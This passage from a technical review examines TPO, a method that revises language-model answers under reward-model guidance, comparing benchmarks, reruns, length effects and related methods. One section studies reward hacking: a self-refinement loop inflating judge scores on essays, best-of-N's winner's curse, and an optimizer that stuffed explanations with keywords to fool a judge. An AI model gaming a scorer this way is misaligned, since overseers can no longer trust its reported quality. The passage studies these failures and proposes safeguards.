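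When Tulu guided the revisions of the unaligned model, the returned answers had higher average FsfairX scores than when FsfairX itself guided them (0.1 versus −0.6 on HH-RLHF, and −4.1 versus −4.8 on BeaverTails). One would normally expect the opposite, since picking answers by their FsfairX score gives them an advantage on that score. Selecting by Tulu's scores may have produced better drafts to revise. The cache doesn't guarantee a rise on a reward that didn't choose the answers, so the 4.2-point rise on HH-RLHF can't be an automatic result of keeping the answer with the best FsfairX score. Selection could still have contributed if the two reward models give high scores to similar answers.

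### Width, depth and spread

To separate the effects of width and depth, Li and colleagues ran the unaligned model on HH-RLHF with 5, 10, 15 and 20 answers per round. More answers per round led to higher rewards, up to a plateau. Extra rounds could make up for fewer answers per round. Two rounds of 15 answers, three rounds of 10 and four rounds of five all reached about the same score.

By the formulas given earlier, two rounds of 15 take 49 calls to the policy model and 45 scored answers, three rounds of 10 take 46 calls and 40 scored answers, and four rounds of five take 33 calls and 25 scored answers. Using more, smaller rounds therefore takes less computation to reach this level. But it is also slower, since four rounds require 13 consecutive stages of generation, compared with seven for two rounds. A service with spare processors and users who want fast answers might well prefer fewer,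 larger rounds.

Picking the best-scoring answer from each sample would produce roughly this plateau. A larger sample supplies a better draft for the next rewrite, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If scores are normally distributed, increasing the sample from five answers to 10 raises the expected best score by 0.38 standard deviations, from 10 to 15 by 0.20, and from 15 to 20 by 0.13.

With the largest setting, five rounds of 20 answers, the unaligned model scored 0.4 on HH-RLHF and −4.1 on BeaverTails. These scores were 1.0 and 0.7 points higher than with the default setting, but required nearly seven times as many calls.

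Li and colleagues also measured how much scores varied between answers to the same query, using the standard deviation of the rewards for five generations from each model, with and without TPO. The unaligned model's scores varied more than the preference-trained models' scores without TPO, but less with it. TPO also reduced the variation in the preference-trained models. The researchers call this inference stability and suggest that a more stable model is less likely to produce unexpected answers, such as harmful ones.

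A smaller spread is welcome if the average is also higher, as it was here. But five rewrites of one draft under the same instructions will resemble each other whether or not the draft is good. The variation that matters to a user who sends a query once is the variation in the returned answer between full runs of the procedure, each with new first answers and new critiques.

### Reruns on compressed and newer models

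*Textual Self-attention Network* (TSAN) partially replicates the original TPO result. It runs TPO with the same reward model and a compressed version of the same unaligned model, which stores each weight in about four bits, and samples four answers per round instead of five. The average reward on HH-RLHF rose from −6.65 to −2.96 in three rounds, a gain of 3.7 points that is close to the original 3.5. On BeaverTails it rose from −10.07 to −6.67 in three rounds and to −6.53 after five.

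The reward levels are much lower than in the original experiments, where the unaligned model started at −4.1 on HH-RLHF. Compression may be part of the reason, but it can't be the only cause, because Mistral-Small, which the researchers don't list as compressed, started at −3.11 in their experiments and at −0.4 in those of Li and colleagues. The two groups may have used different HH-RLHF samples, length limits or conversation formats.

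The results only partly supported the claim that TPO can match preference training. On BeaverTails, the compressed unaligned model with TPO scored higher than the compressed versions of Llama-3.1-70B-DPO (−7.30) and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (−7.50). On HH-RLHF, it scored slightly lower than the compressed DPO model (−2.94) and half a point lower than the compressed Instruct model (−2.45).

The HH-RLHF average also stayed at −2.96 between the third round and the fifth. Each query's best score cannot fall, so almost none of the 500 queries can have gained a better answer in those two rounds. Sampling eight more answers independently should have raised the average, since the expected maximum of 24 answers is about 0.18 standard deviations higher than that of 16. Perhaps the late rewrites were near-copies of an answer that the model could no longer improve, or were consistently worse than it.

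The same paper reports rewards for TSAN, the variant that merges several good answers, and for some newer models. These include gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of models with published weights, and Qwen-3-Plus, Alibaba's proprietary model. The table shows the average reward of ordinary answers and of the answers returned after five rounds.

| Policy model | Method | HH-RLHF, ordinary | HH-RLHF, returned | BeaverTails, ordinary | BeaverTails, returned |
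|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT (4-bit) | TPO | −6.65 | −2.96 | −10.07 | −6.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT (4-bit) | TSAN | −6.65 | −2.88 | −10.07 | −6.45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (4-bit) | TSAN | −2.45 | −1.52 | −7.50 | −6.44 |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 | TSAN | −3.11 | −2.46 | −6.95 | −6.13 |
| gpt-oss 20B | TPO | 1.63 | 1.44 | −7.45 | −6.20 |
| gpt-oss 20B | TSAN | 1.63 | 1.68 | −7.45 | −5.98 |
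| gpt-oss 120B | TSAN | 2.52 | 2.57 | −6.54 | −5.57 |
| Qwen-3-Plus | TSAN | 2.47 | 1.96 | −4.26 | −3.05 |

On the unaligned model, TSAN scores less than a tenth of a point higher than TPO on both benchmarks. TSAN's largest gain in reward was on MATH-500, where the compressed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rose from −8.34 to −3.03.

Scores on BeaverTails improve in every row. On HH-RLHF the gains shrink as the policy model gets better, and two of the newer models end up with lower scores than they started with. Bad critiques alone can't explain those two declines, because the returned answer should score at least as high as the best of the first four, which should on average beat a single ordinary answer from the same model. Either the ordinary answers were generated with different settings, such as another prompt or length limit, or the answers in the table were not always the highest-scoring ones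 in the cache. Either problem could also have affected the small gains for the two gpt-oss models. It's therefore unclear whether revision has stopped helping strong models on these conversations or the two sets of answers aren't comparable.

In *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared TPO with their own method, TMPC, which stores high-scoring passages and builds new answers around them. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model they had trained on 6,000 pairs of long answers from HH-RLHF. They reported that TPO needed four rounds and 20 model calls to match the average reward TMPC reached in 10 calls. TPO's reward must therefore have kept rising after the second round, on the same small model whose average reward fell in the original experiments. The two results are compatible if Wang and colleagues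 scored only the returned answers, because the cache keeps the reward of those answers from falling.

Extra rounds of TPO helped only marginally on 500 short programming problems, where the guiding reward was the pass rate on each problem's tests. After four of them, TPO had solved 48% of the problems, compared with 61% for TMPC. A program that fails a test often needs one specific repair, and rewriting the whole answer is an inefficient way to find it.

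All the policy models in the original experiments date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Research on newer models has mostly tested related methods and measured accuracy instead of the guiding score. In *EMO*, Xia, Tang and Deng (2026) used written feedback from a judging model to revise a policy model's instructions separately for each question. The judge also scored each answer from 0 to 10, and the program returned the highest-scoring one. Over four rounds, this raised accuracy by an average of about 7.6 percentage points across eight models, but by only 1.66 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the most recent of the three Qwen generations they compared. Xia and colleagues note that this selection rule keeps the best score found so far, but the answer with that score may be wrong.

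Most of the improvement also came in the early rounds in *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), where GPT-5 mini, o4-mini and o3-mini attempted mathematics problems with feedback for 50 rounds. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition, the average gain was 16.7% over the first 20 rounds and 2.2% over the remaining 30. Neither study tracked the average guiding reward from round to round, so we can't infer from them how far TPO would raise it on 2026 models.

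## Do independent measures agree that the answers are better?

TPO improved all three main policy models on all four benchmarks that have their own measure of success. The gains are large on two, but most of the gain on one of these disappears when scores are corrected for answer length. All the graders were automatic, so these results don't settle whether people would prefer the revised answers.

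### Four benchmarks with their own measures

MATH-500 is the most independent of the four, since it compares the model's final answer with a known correct one. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, and a classifier called WildGuard labels each response as a refusal or compliance. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard have no correct answers to check against, so a language model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model. The score is a win rate, the percentage of comparisons that the tested model wins.

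The table shows the percentages that Li and colleagues published. TPO ran for two rounds with five answers per round unless the table gives another setting.

| Policy model | Method (guiding reward) | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT (unaligned) | Ordinary answers | 16.8 | 27.8 | 44.1 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
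| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | TPO (FsfairX) | 40.5 | 33.0 | 69.7 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | TPO (Tulu) | 39.5 | 33.2 | 70.5 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | TPO (FsfairX), five rounds of 20 | 55.7 | 37.8 | 77.5 | 89.6 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-DPO | Ordinary answers | 23.1 | 32.3 | 50.4 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Ordinary answers | 34.9 | 36.9 | 59.0 | 88.7 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | TPO (FsfairX) | 48.5 | 39.1 | 69.5 | 89.6 | 71.6 |
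| Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 | Ordinary answers | 38.5 | 45.7 | 53.8 | 87.1 | 57.6 |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct-2409 | TPO (FsfairX) | 60.5 | 53.4 | 72.2 | 90.7 | 62.2 |

The mathematics result is the strongest evidence that the answers are better, because presentation doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. With TPO, the unaligned model solved 47 more of the 500 problems. Selection may still account for much of the gain, since a reward model with some ability to recognise sound mathematics would raise accuracy by choosing better answers, without any rewriting. The largest setting solved only three more problems than the default.

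The unaligned model gained 2.6 points on XSTest, or about 12 of the 450 prompts. The standard error of a score on 450 prompts is about 1.5 points, so this gain could be partly luck. But all three models improved, so TPO is unlikely to have harmed this kind of safety.

Arena-Hard shows the largest gain outside AlpacaEval's raw win rate, from 44.1% to 69.7%. With Tulu as the guide, the unaligned model reached 70.5%, above the leaderboard score of Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model almost six times its size. But a judge model is a much less independent check than an answer key, because it can share the reward model's weaknesses. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), researchers inspected more than 100 critique-based revisions and found that judges gave high scores to answers containing real mistakes for stylistic reasons, such as being easy to follow. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*,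 Wahi (2026) describes a judge that rated a software package four out of five for robustness and praised its conventional naming. The package reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the program, and a human expert gave it one out of five.

### How much of the gain is length?

Judge models tend to favour longer answers, so AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate. A regression estimates how much the difference in length affects the judge's choices, then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length.

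For the unaligned model, TPO raised the raw win rate by 23.7 points and the length-controlled rate by 5.2. The gains were 13.6 and 2.2 points for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and 22.0 and 7.7 for Mistral-Small. Before TPO, each model's raw rate was lower than its length-controlled rate, which suggests that its answers were shorter than the reference model's. After TPO, each model's raw rate was higher than its length-controlled rate. Most likely, TPO turned relatively short answers into relatively long ones, and the judge rewarded the extra length.

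Llama-3.1-70B-DPO, which was trained using the same reward model that guided TPO, has a raw win rate of 23.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.5% for TPO. After correcting for length, the two are almost level, at 32.3% for DPO and 33.0% for TPO, so most of TPO's apparent advantage on this benchmark comes from writing longer answers. The Arena-Hard figures are not corrected for length, so some of the gain there may have the same cause.

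The case study on finding water in the desert illustrates what the extra words contain. The chosen response has about 250 words and the final one about 425. The rewrite keeps nearly every sentence of the original and adds an example to each method, such as fog harvesting in the Atacama Desert. It also recommends water-efficient appliances, which doesn't fit a question about how to get water in a desert.

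Length control can also overcorrect. If the added examples are useful, the judge should reward them, but the regression removes that credit along with the bias. The true improvement on AlpacaEval could therefore lie anywhere between the two figures. Some evidence from human readers favours the lower one. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), annotators compared documents with versions that language models had revised in ten successive steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits, but its heavy insertions shifted the meaning and lowered its ratings. GPT-4o changed less and was less often correct, but it improved documents more steadily. For all the models, excessive insertions made readers like a document less, even when the added text was correct. This finding applies only loosely to answers, because additions may harm a document with a settled purpose more than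 an answer to a question.

### A check with a second reward model

In the run guided by Tulu, average FsfairX scores rose even though FsfairX had no part in choosing the answers, so TPO can't have been exploiting only the quirks of one reward model. The other benchmarks support this, since the unaligned model's results under the two reward models differ by no more than 1.2 points on any measure in the table.

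This check can't detect a flaw that both reward models share. With Tulu as the guiding reward model, the raw AlpacaEval rate rose by 22.7 points and the length-controlled rate by 5.4, almost the same pattern as before. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family and were trained on preference judgements, so it would not be surprising if both favoured long answers. If they do, their agreement is weak evidence that the extra length is welcome.

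### Weaker results in a rerun and on newer models

*Textual Self-attention Network* reports a much smaller improvement from TPO on Arena-Hard 2, a later and more difficult version of Arena-Hard. With the compressed version of the unaligned model, TPO raised the score only from 5.5% to 6.0%. XSTest accuracy rose from 75.2% to 76.6%, and MATH-500 accuracy rose from 22.0% to 32.0%, slightly more than the original gain of 9.4 points.

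Length explains much less of the AlpacaEval gain in this rerun. After five rounds, the raw win rate had risen from 4.9% to 22.2% and the length-controlled rate from 3.0% to 18.3%. But both starting rates are suspiciously low, far below those in the table above. As with the reward scores, compression can't be the only cause, since Mistral-Small solved 27.6% of the MATH-500 problems in this rerun and 57.6% in the original tests. Something in the setup seems to have held all the scores down. If it was a fault that rewriting can repair, such as answers that break off early, TPO would get a gain from repairing it that it wouldn't get in a working system. The gains in the last two rounds again look like the result of added length, since those rounds raised the raw win rate by 2.0 points and the length-controlled rate by 0.3, and didn't raise accuracy on MATH-500 or XSTest.

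With gpt-oss 20B, a stronger and more recent model, five rounds of TPO brought small gains of 2.4 points in raw win rate, 2.3 in length-controlled win rate, 2.7 on Arena-Hard 2 and 1.5 on XSTest. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 96.0% to 95.0%, a loss of five problems. TSAN did better with the same model, raising the length-controlled win rate by 6.3 points, Arena-Hard 2 by 10.3 and MATH-500 by 1.6. TPO's raw and length-controlled gains were similar, which suggests that longer answers were not the main cause of the improvement, perhaps because gpt-oss's answers are already long.

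TSAN's results with Qwen-3-Plus conflict, even between measures that both rely on a judge model. The length-controlled win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%, although the raw win rate rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, while the Arena-Hard 2 score rose from 47.3% to 72.1%. Accuracy on MATH-500, which has an answer key, rose only slightly, from 90.0% to 90.8%.

### Judge scores that rise while human scores fall

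Reward hacking is best known from training, where a model's weights gradually adapt to the flaws of a reward model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also occur while a model with fixed weights revises its answers. Unlike the TPO and TSAN experiments, the study also had people grade the results.

The task was to improve 23 college application essays written by people. One language model served as both judge and author. The judge gave each essay written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and the author revised the essay in response. Both used the same rubric, which covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, along with an overall score. After five rounds, there were six versions of each essay, including the original. Each new version replaced the last whether or not its score had gone up.

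The researchers suspected that the judge and the author might start misreading the rubric in the same way if both saw the same history. They therefore let each see either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, they obtained 92 sequences from GPT-3.5 and 92 from GPT-4.

The researchers hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities, tested them on essays of known quality, and assigned three to each essay. No annotator saw two versions of the same essay in one sequence, so nobody could reward an essay just for having changed. The researchers also had the same language model grade each essay without seeing the earlier conversation. This "offline" judge had no influence on the rewriting.

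With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores dropped in the last round. The offline judge, which used the same model and rubric, stayed close to the annotators. The inflated scores therefore came from judging inside the loop rather than from a general weakness in GPT-3.5's grading.

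The gap between the judge and the annotators depended more on whether the judge and the author shared the same context than on how much context they had. The gap was clear when both could see the same number of previous rounds, and it was wider when both saw three than when both saw one. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even though the pair had more information in total than when both saw one.

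The human and judge scores kept rising together only for conventions. For depth, details and style, the annotators saw no further improvement after the first rewrite, or saw the essays get worse in the last few rounds. Pan and colleagues propose that because the author and the judge are the same model, they rely on the same misleading signs of quality, so the author moves towards text that the judge overrates.

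GPT-4's judge scores were also higher than the human ones, but both sets of scores rose in the later rounds, so the effect was much weaker. Both models are now several generations old. The experiment shows that such a loop can go wrong without any training, but not how often this happens with current models.

TPO differs from this setup in two ways. Its reward model is a separate model that reads only the query and one finished answer, like the offline judge, so a shared conversation can't sway it. But TPO keeps whichever answer scores highest, whereas Pan and colleagues never used the scores to choose between versions. Choosing this way adds a different risk, because the highest-scoring answer in a group tends to be one that the reward model overrated.

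### When selection starts to hurt

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper works out the consequences for best-of-N. Let $u$ be the percentile of an answer's guiding reward among all the answers the model might give to a query, so that $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let $r_t(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at that percentile. Best-of-N then has an expected true quality of

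$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r_t(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du.$$

As N grows, the factor $N u^{N-1}$ puts more weight on the highest percentiles, so for large N the result depends almost entirely on whether the highest-scoring answers are good.

An invented example shows how quickly this can matter. Suppose that true quality equals the percentile for the lower 95% of answers, but that the top 5% are worthless answers that the reward model wrongly ranks highest. The formula becomes $f(N) = \frac{N}{N+1}\, 0.95^{N+1}$. Expected quality is 0.45 for a single random answer and peaks at 0.62 for the best of four. With 15 answers, the number TPO scores by default, it falls to 0.41, lower than with no selection, even though the guiding reward keeps rising.

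The paper proves that, under conditions that best-of-N meets, true quality changes direction at most once as N grows. Quality may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Only a rise followed by a fall fits the paper's strict definition of reward hacking, and the turning point is the hacking threshold. So a flawed reward model need not do harm, although the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". Wahi gives the simplest case in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them all correctly, so selecting with it is safe.

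The proposed remedy is to hedge, which means selecting less aggressively. In soft best-of-N, the program draws the returned answer at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

$$\Pr(\text{return answer } i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the guiding reward of answer $i$. At $\lambda = 0$ every answer is equally likely to be chosen, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. At the best $\lambda$, a higher percentile no longer goes with higher true quality among the answers returned. The HedgeTune algorithm finds this $\lambda$, or the best N for ordinary best-of-N. The paper also introduces a variant that draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution. This variant has one parameter to tune and comes very close to the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the model's usual behaviour.

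In one experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and reversed the scores at the top of the range. When they reversed only the top 5%, soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once there were about 50 or more answers to choose from. In a more realistic experiment, they used a larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained small reward models on its preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Hedging stopped the decline in cases where quality peaked and then fell. When a small model's scores were misleading from the start, it was best to ignore them.

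HedgeTune needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, because a developer can't find the peak from the guiding reward alone. The developer has to collect these scores only once, but they must come from people or from a much better judge, which would itself be another imperfect measure.

The single-turn theorem doesn't cover TPO's revision rounds. Each round samples answers from the model with new revision instructions in its prompt, so quality could rise, fall and rise again over several rounds. The published results show no clear turning point. Going from two rounds of five answers to five rounds of 20 raised the unaligned model's length-controlled win rate by 4.8 points and its Arena-Hard score by 7.8, while MATH-500 gained 0.6 and XSTest lost 0.8. The extra rounds and answers may mostly have added length, but by these measures they weren't yet making the answers worse overall.

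### Hacking through text

Wahi's framework puts best-of-N beside two other ways of pursuing a score, changing a model's weights and changing the text it reads. TPO combines selection with text, and that combination removes a limit that selection has by itself. The distribution of answers that best-of-N returns can differ from the model's ordinary distribution by at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the reward model's errors stay within a range of width $M$, a divergence of $d$ can change its average error by at most

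$$M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

For the best of 15 answers, $d$ is at most about 1.8. The average error could then change by up to $0.94M$, nearly the full range, so the guarantee is weak even for selection. For TPO, the sample count gives no guarantee relative to the original model. Wahi points out that when a system changes a prompt and then selects, the limit applies relative to the model with the new prompt. Revision instructions can lead the model to write kinds of answers it would almost never have written as a first draft, including bad ones that the reward model has never scored.

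How far a method shifts a model's probabilities doesn't determine how much harm it does, because the harm depends on which outputs the scorer misjudges. Wahi shows this in a model with only five possible outputs. When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, selection first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as the number of samples grows. A method that can shift the probabilities only by a limited amount ends at 0.60. But when the scorer overrates a worthless output that is already common, even the limited method ends at 0.04.

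Wahi's earlier field report describes a system that checked contract clauses for violations. One of its measures was how often a judge model rated the system's written reasons as matching those of a human reviewer. An automatic optimizer, which rewrote the system's instructions to raise its scores, added an instruction to wrap every explanation in a fixed preamble full of keywords that the judge weighted heavily. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying violations didn't change.

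The compliance test sets in that report had fewer than 20 cases each, and the pass rates come from single runs, so the exact percentages mean little. The optimizer was also revising instructions for many future documents, whereas TPO revises one answer and then discards its critiques, so a trick it finds on one query can't carry over to the next. The example still shows the kind of change to look for in a revised answer, because adding approved words required no access to the answer key, broke no rule, and was easier than finding violations more accurately.

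### Safeguards

The most obvious safeguard is a held-out judge, an evaluator that takes no part in choosing or criticising answers. It works only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the guiding reward. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics problems. Unlike TPO, the experiment trained the policy model, Gemma-3-12B, with the model's own judgements as the reward, so it is only a parallel. In three of five runs, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose sharply, in one run from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 24%. In that same run, the proportion of wrong answers accepted by a judge from a different family, Qwen3-4B, also rose, from 35% to 62%.

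Changing the checking method worked better than changing the judge. When the verifier solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer and then compared its own answer with the proposed one, it accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers. This is a reason to check TPO's answers with answer keys, tests or independent solutions wherever a task allows them, rather than rely on a panel of similar reward models. Those models might all favour long answers, as FsfairX and Tulu appear to do.

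Judge models are weakest on open-ended writing, which has no answer key. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge model's scores for stories differed significantly from human scores on all 11 dimensions of creativity. On several dimensions, including originality, the judge gave full marks to every story written by a language model. If a judge gives every draft full marks, its scores can't show whether revision made the text better or worse, so developers need people to read at least a sample of the answers for this kind of task.

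Early stopping is the other main safeguard, and it also depends on an independent measure. Li and colleagues settled on two rounds because the guiding reward gained most in the first. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it is unreliable protection against reward hacking because true quality can start to fall well before the guiding reward levels off. It is safer to run several depths and widths on a few hundred queries, have people or a held-out measure grade the returned answers, and choose the settings with the highest grades. The graders should see each answer by itself, as the annotators and the offline judge did in the essay experiment, and the results should include a comparison at equal length.

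## Does the critique add anything that the score alone does not?

The critique probably adds something, but less than TPO's overall gains suggest. In several related experiments, language models improved a great deal without any critique, just by reading their earlier answers with scores attached, or only the earlier answers that had scored well. Li and colleagues did not run TPO with only the critique removed, so how much the critique contributes is still unknown.

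### How to isolate the words

A round of TPO changes several things at once. The reward model picks the draft to revise, the policy model reads a good answer beside a bad one, the critique and instructions go into the prompt, and the program selects again among the rewrites. Any of these could improve the returned answer. Four simpler procedures help to separate them:

- Best-of-N uses scores only for selection. If it does as well as TPO for the same computation, revision adds nothing.
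- The policy model can read its earlier answers with their numerical scores and no critique. If that works as well, there is no need to translate the numbers into words.
- It can read only its high-scoring answers, with neither scores nor critique. If that works, good examples are enough.
- It can criticise the best answer without seeing the rejected one. Both this procedure and TPO include a critique, so the difference between them measures the value of the contrast, not of the words.

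### TPO against plain revision and best-of-N

Li and colleagues ran a version without a rejected response, called the revision baseline. In each round, the policy model receives the best answer in the cache, analyses its strengths and weaknesses, and rewrites it. The prompt doesn't indicate that the answer won a comparison, but the reward model still determines which answer is best.

The unaligned model's average reward rose steadily under both procedures, and TPO led only from the second round. In the first round, a well-chosen draft and ordinary self-criticism seem to have been enough to match it. For the models that already had preference training, revision added little, while TPO kept raising the average reward.

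That second result counts against the explanation that TPO's curve rises only because the rewrites are near-copies of a well-chosen draft. The revision baseline also starts from the best answer in the cache, so copying should have raised its average too. Something about the rejected response must have helped the preference-trained models. It may have led to a sharper critique or supplied material for the rewrite, as it perhaps did with Animaker in the animation example. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because it removed the rejected text and the labels "chosen" and "rejected" together. Li and colleagues also compared the two procedures only on the guiding reward, so it's unclear whether TPO would also lead on a benchmark.

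One test compared TPO's default setting with selection alone, using best-of-30 and best-of-60. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to 100 queries from each of AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF. TPO won 65.2% of comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60, although it sampled only 15 answers. With 300 comparisons the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so neither result is likely to be luck. But TPO's lead over an even split halved when its competitor's samples doubled from 30 to 60. If the trend continued, best-of-120 would roughly match TPO.

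Extra computation doesn't explain TPO's win. TPO generates 15 answers, and the critiques and instructions bring its total to 19 calls, compared with 30 or 60 for best-of-N sampling. Its calls are longer, since many include earlier answers. TPO's estimated 9.3 PFLOPs per query corresponds to about 66,000 tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. Best-of-60 would process that many if each query and answer together came to 1,100 tokens. By that reckoning, best-of-60 is a reasonably fair comparison.

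Length is a more serious problem. Li and colleagues did not correct the win rates for length here, and on AlpacaEval 2 that correction removed most of TPO's gain over ordinary answers. Best-of-N cannot return anything longer than its longest first draft, whereas TPO can keep adding to a draft. A win rate 7.5 points above an even split could easily come from GPT-4's preference for longer answers.

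Even a length-corrected win would show only that revision beats selection. It wouldn't show that revision needs a critique.

### Scores in place of words

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave the model numerical scores without critiques. They call the method in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL). After each attempt, the program adds the answer and its score to the prompt, with the word "Reward" before the number, and the model tries again. In the main version, the prompt alternates between an instruction to produce something completely different from every earlier attempt and an instruction to use those attempts to earn a higher reward. In a second version, the model chooses between the two.

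The most striking results are for the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 attempted 100 puzzles up to 50 times each. The main version of ICRL solved 90% and the version with a free choice 84%. Best-of-N solved 49%. Self-Refine, in which the model comments on its own answers, solved 47%, and Reflexion, in which the model turns a score into a written reflection, solved 44%.

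A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt so far had been correct. The 90% therefore measures how often the model found a solution, and a user who couldn't check the arithmetic might not know which attempt to trust. The best-of-N figure has the same advantage, because Song and colleagues used the true answer to pick the best attempt.

They describe the experiment as essentially a comparison of scalar with verbal feedback, but the methods also differed in the information they received. Reflexion received the rewards and Self-Refine did not, so Reflexion is the better stand-in for a textual reward. The rewards were also unusually informative, because GPT-4.1, under a separate prompt, scored each step on whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, giving 3 for "sure", 1 for "likely" and 0 for "impossible".

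Scoring each step can show where an attempt went wrong. In one attempt with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model first computed 10 − 4 = 6, which left 6, 9 and 13. This step scored 3, since (13 − 9) × 6 is 24. The model then computed 13 − 6 = 7, which left 7 and 9 and scored 0. The two scores show that the first step was right and the second was the mistake. A written critique could hardly be more useful. TPO's reward model gives one number to a whole answer, so its score does not show which step was wrong.

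But scores for each step can't fully explain ICRL's success, because it also did well in creative writing, where each text received a single score. The task was to write four paragraphs that ended in four unrelated sentences, and GPT-4.1 rated each text's coherence from 1 to 10. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled measure, ICRL's texts won 86.3% of comparisons with Self-Refine and 93.8% with best-of-N. Its lead was much smaller against Reflexion, whose written feedback drew on the same score. ICRL won 59.5% of those comparisons, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

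The gap also narrowed in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, where Song and colleagues gave the other methods the rewards from the current attempt before the feedback step. With GPT-4.1 mini, ICRL reached an average best score of 88 out of 100, compared with 83 for Self-Refine, 75 for best-of-N and 74 for Reflexion.

Self-Refine did as well as ICRL or better in some settings. With Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, Self-Refine solved 83.3% of the AIME competition problems and ICRL solved 80.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The methods tied on AIME when the same model ran outside reasoning mode with a context limit of 16,000 tokens. They also tied on HMMT, a harder competition, with Microsoft's Phi-4. In creative writing with Phi-4, Self-Refine won 52.0% of comparisons with ICRL. Still, ICRL won more often than it lost across models, and Self-Refine and Reflexion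 had nearly twice its compute budget in the mathematics tests.

To check that the model was using the numerical rewards, Song and colleagues replaced them all with zero, and performance dropped. It also dropped when the prompt kept only the last three attempts, and when the model was told only to try something different and received no rewards. This last test is the most useful because it shows that variety alone doesn't account for the gains. In the Game of 24, a reward of zero means that a step has made the puzzle impossible, so the zero-reward test gave the model false information about its good steps. The drop in that test may therefore overstate how much true rewards help compared with none.

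Another experiment made the score almost the only source of new information. GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording the generated text covered. ICRL reached 0.59 after 200 attempts, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent samples, 0.45 for Self-Refine and 0.46 for Reflexion. A model can't work out wording it has never seen by criticising its own drafts, but it can keep whatever raises the score. The measure doesn't penalise extra words, so longer abstracts may account for some of the gain. The reward was also calculated from the correct text and so gave the model information about it, whereas a preference model has no correct text to compare with.

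There is also some evidence from inside a model. Song and colleagues randomly labelled earlier creative texts with a reward of 1 or 10 and measured Qwen3-32B's attention to each. Of 2,048 attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the prompt the model draws on, 29.1% responded to the label, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some of these heads attended more to texts labelled as good, and others to texts labelled as bad.

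Leaving scores out of TPO's prompts therefore looks like a missed opportunity. Adding them might help, but a preference score of −0.3 means little until the model has seen several others for the same query, while a coherence rating of 8 out of 10 is clear on its own.

### Good answers without scores

A model may not need to see the scores either. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) studies reward-filtered sequential best-of-n, a method that uses a reward model to choose which earlier answers the policy model reads, without showing it the scores. The policy model samples an answer, and the program adds it to the prompt if its reward is at least a threshold $\gamma$. The policy model then generates the next answer from the query and all the accepted answers. After $n$ samples, the program returns the one with the highest reward.

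Their explanation for why this should work rests on an assumption about training data. They suppose that the data came from several kinds of writer, or reference policies, and that each sequence of answers in the data came from one writer. A model that has learned this data perfectly will treat the answers in its prompt as evidence about which writer it is imitating. For a query $x$ and a prompt $h$ containing the query and earlier answers, the probability of the next answer $a$ is

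$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{\tau} \pi_\tau(a \mid x)\, P(\tau \mid h),$$

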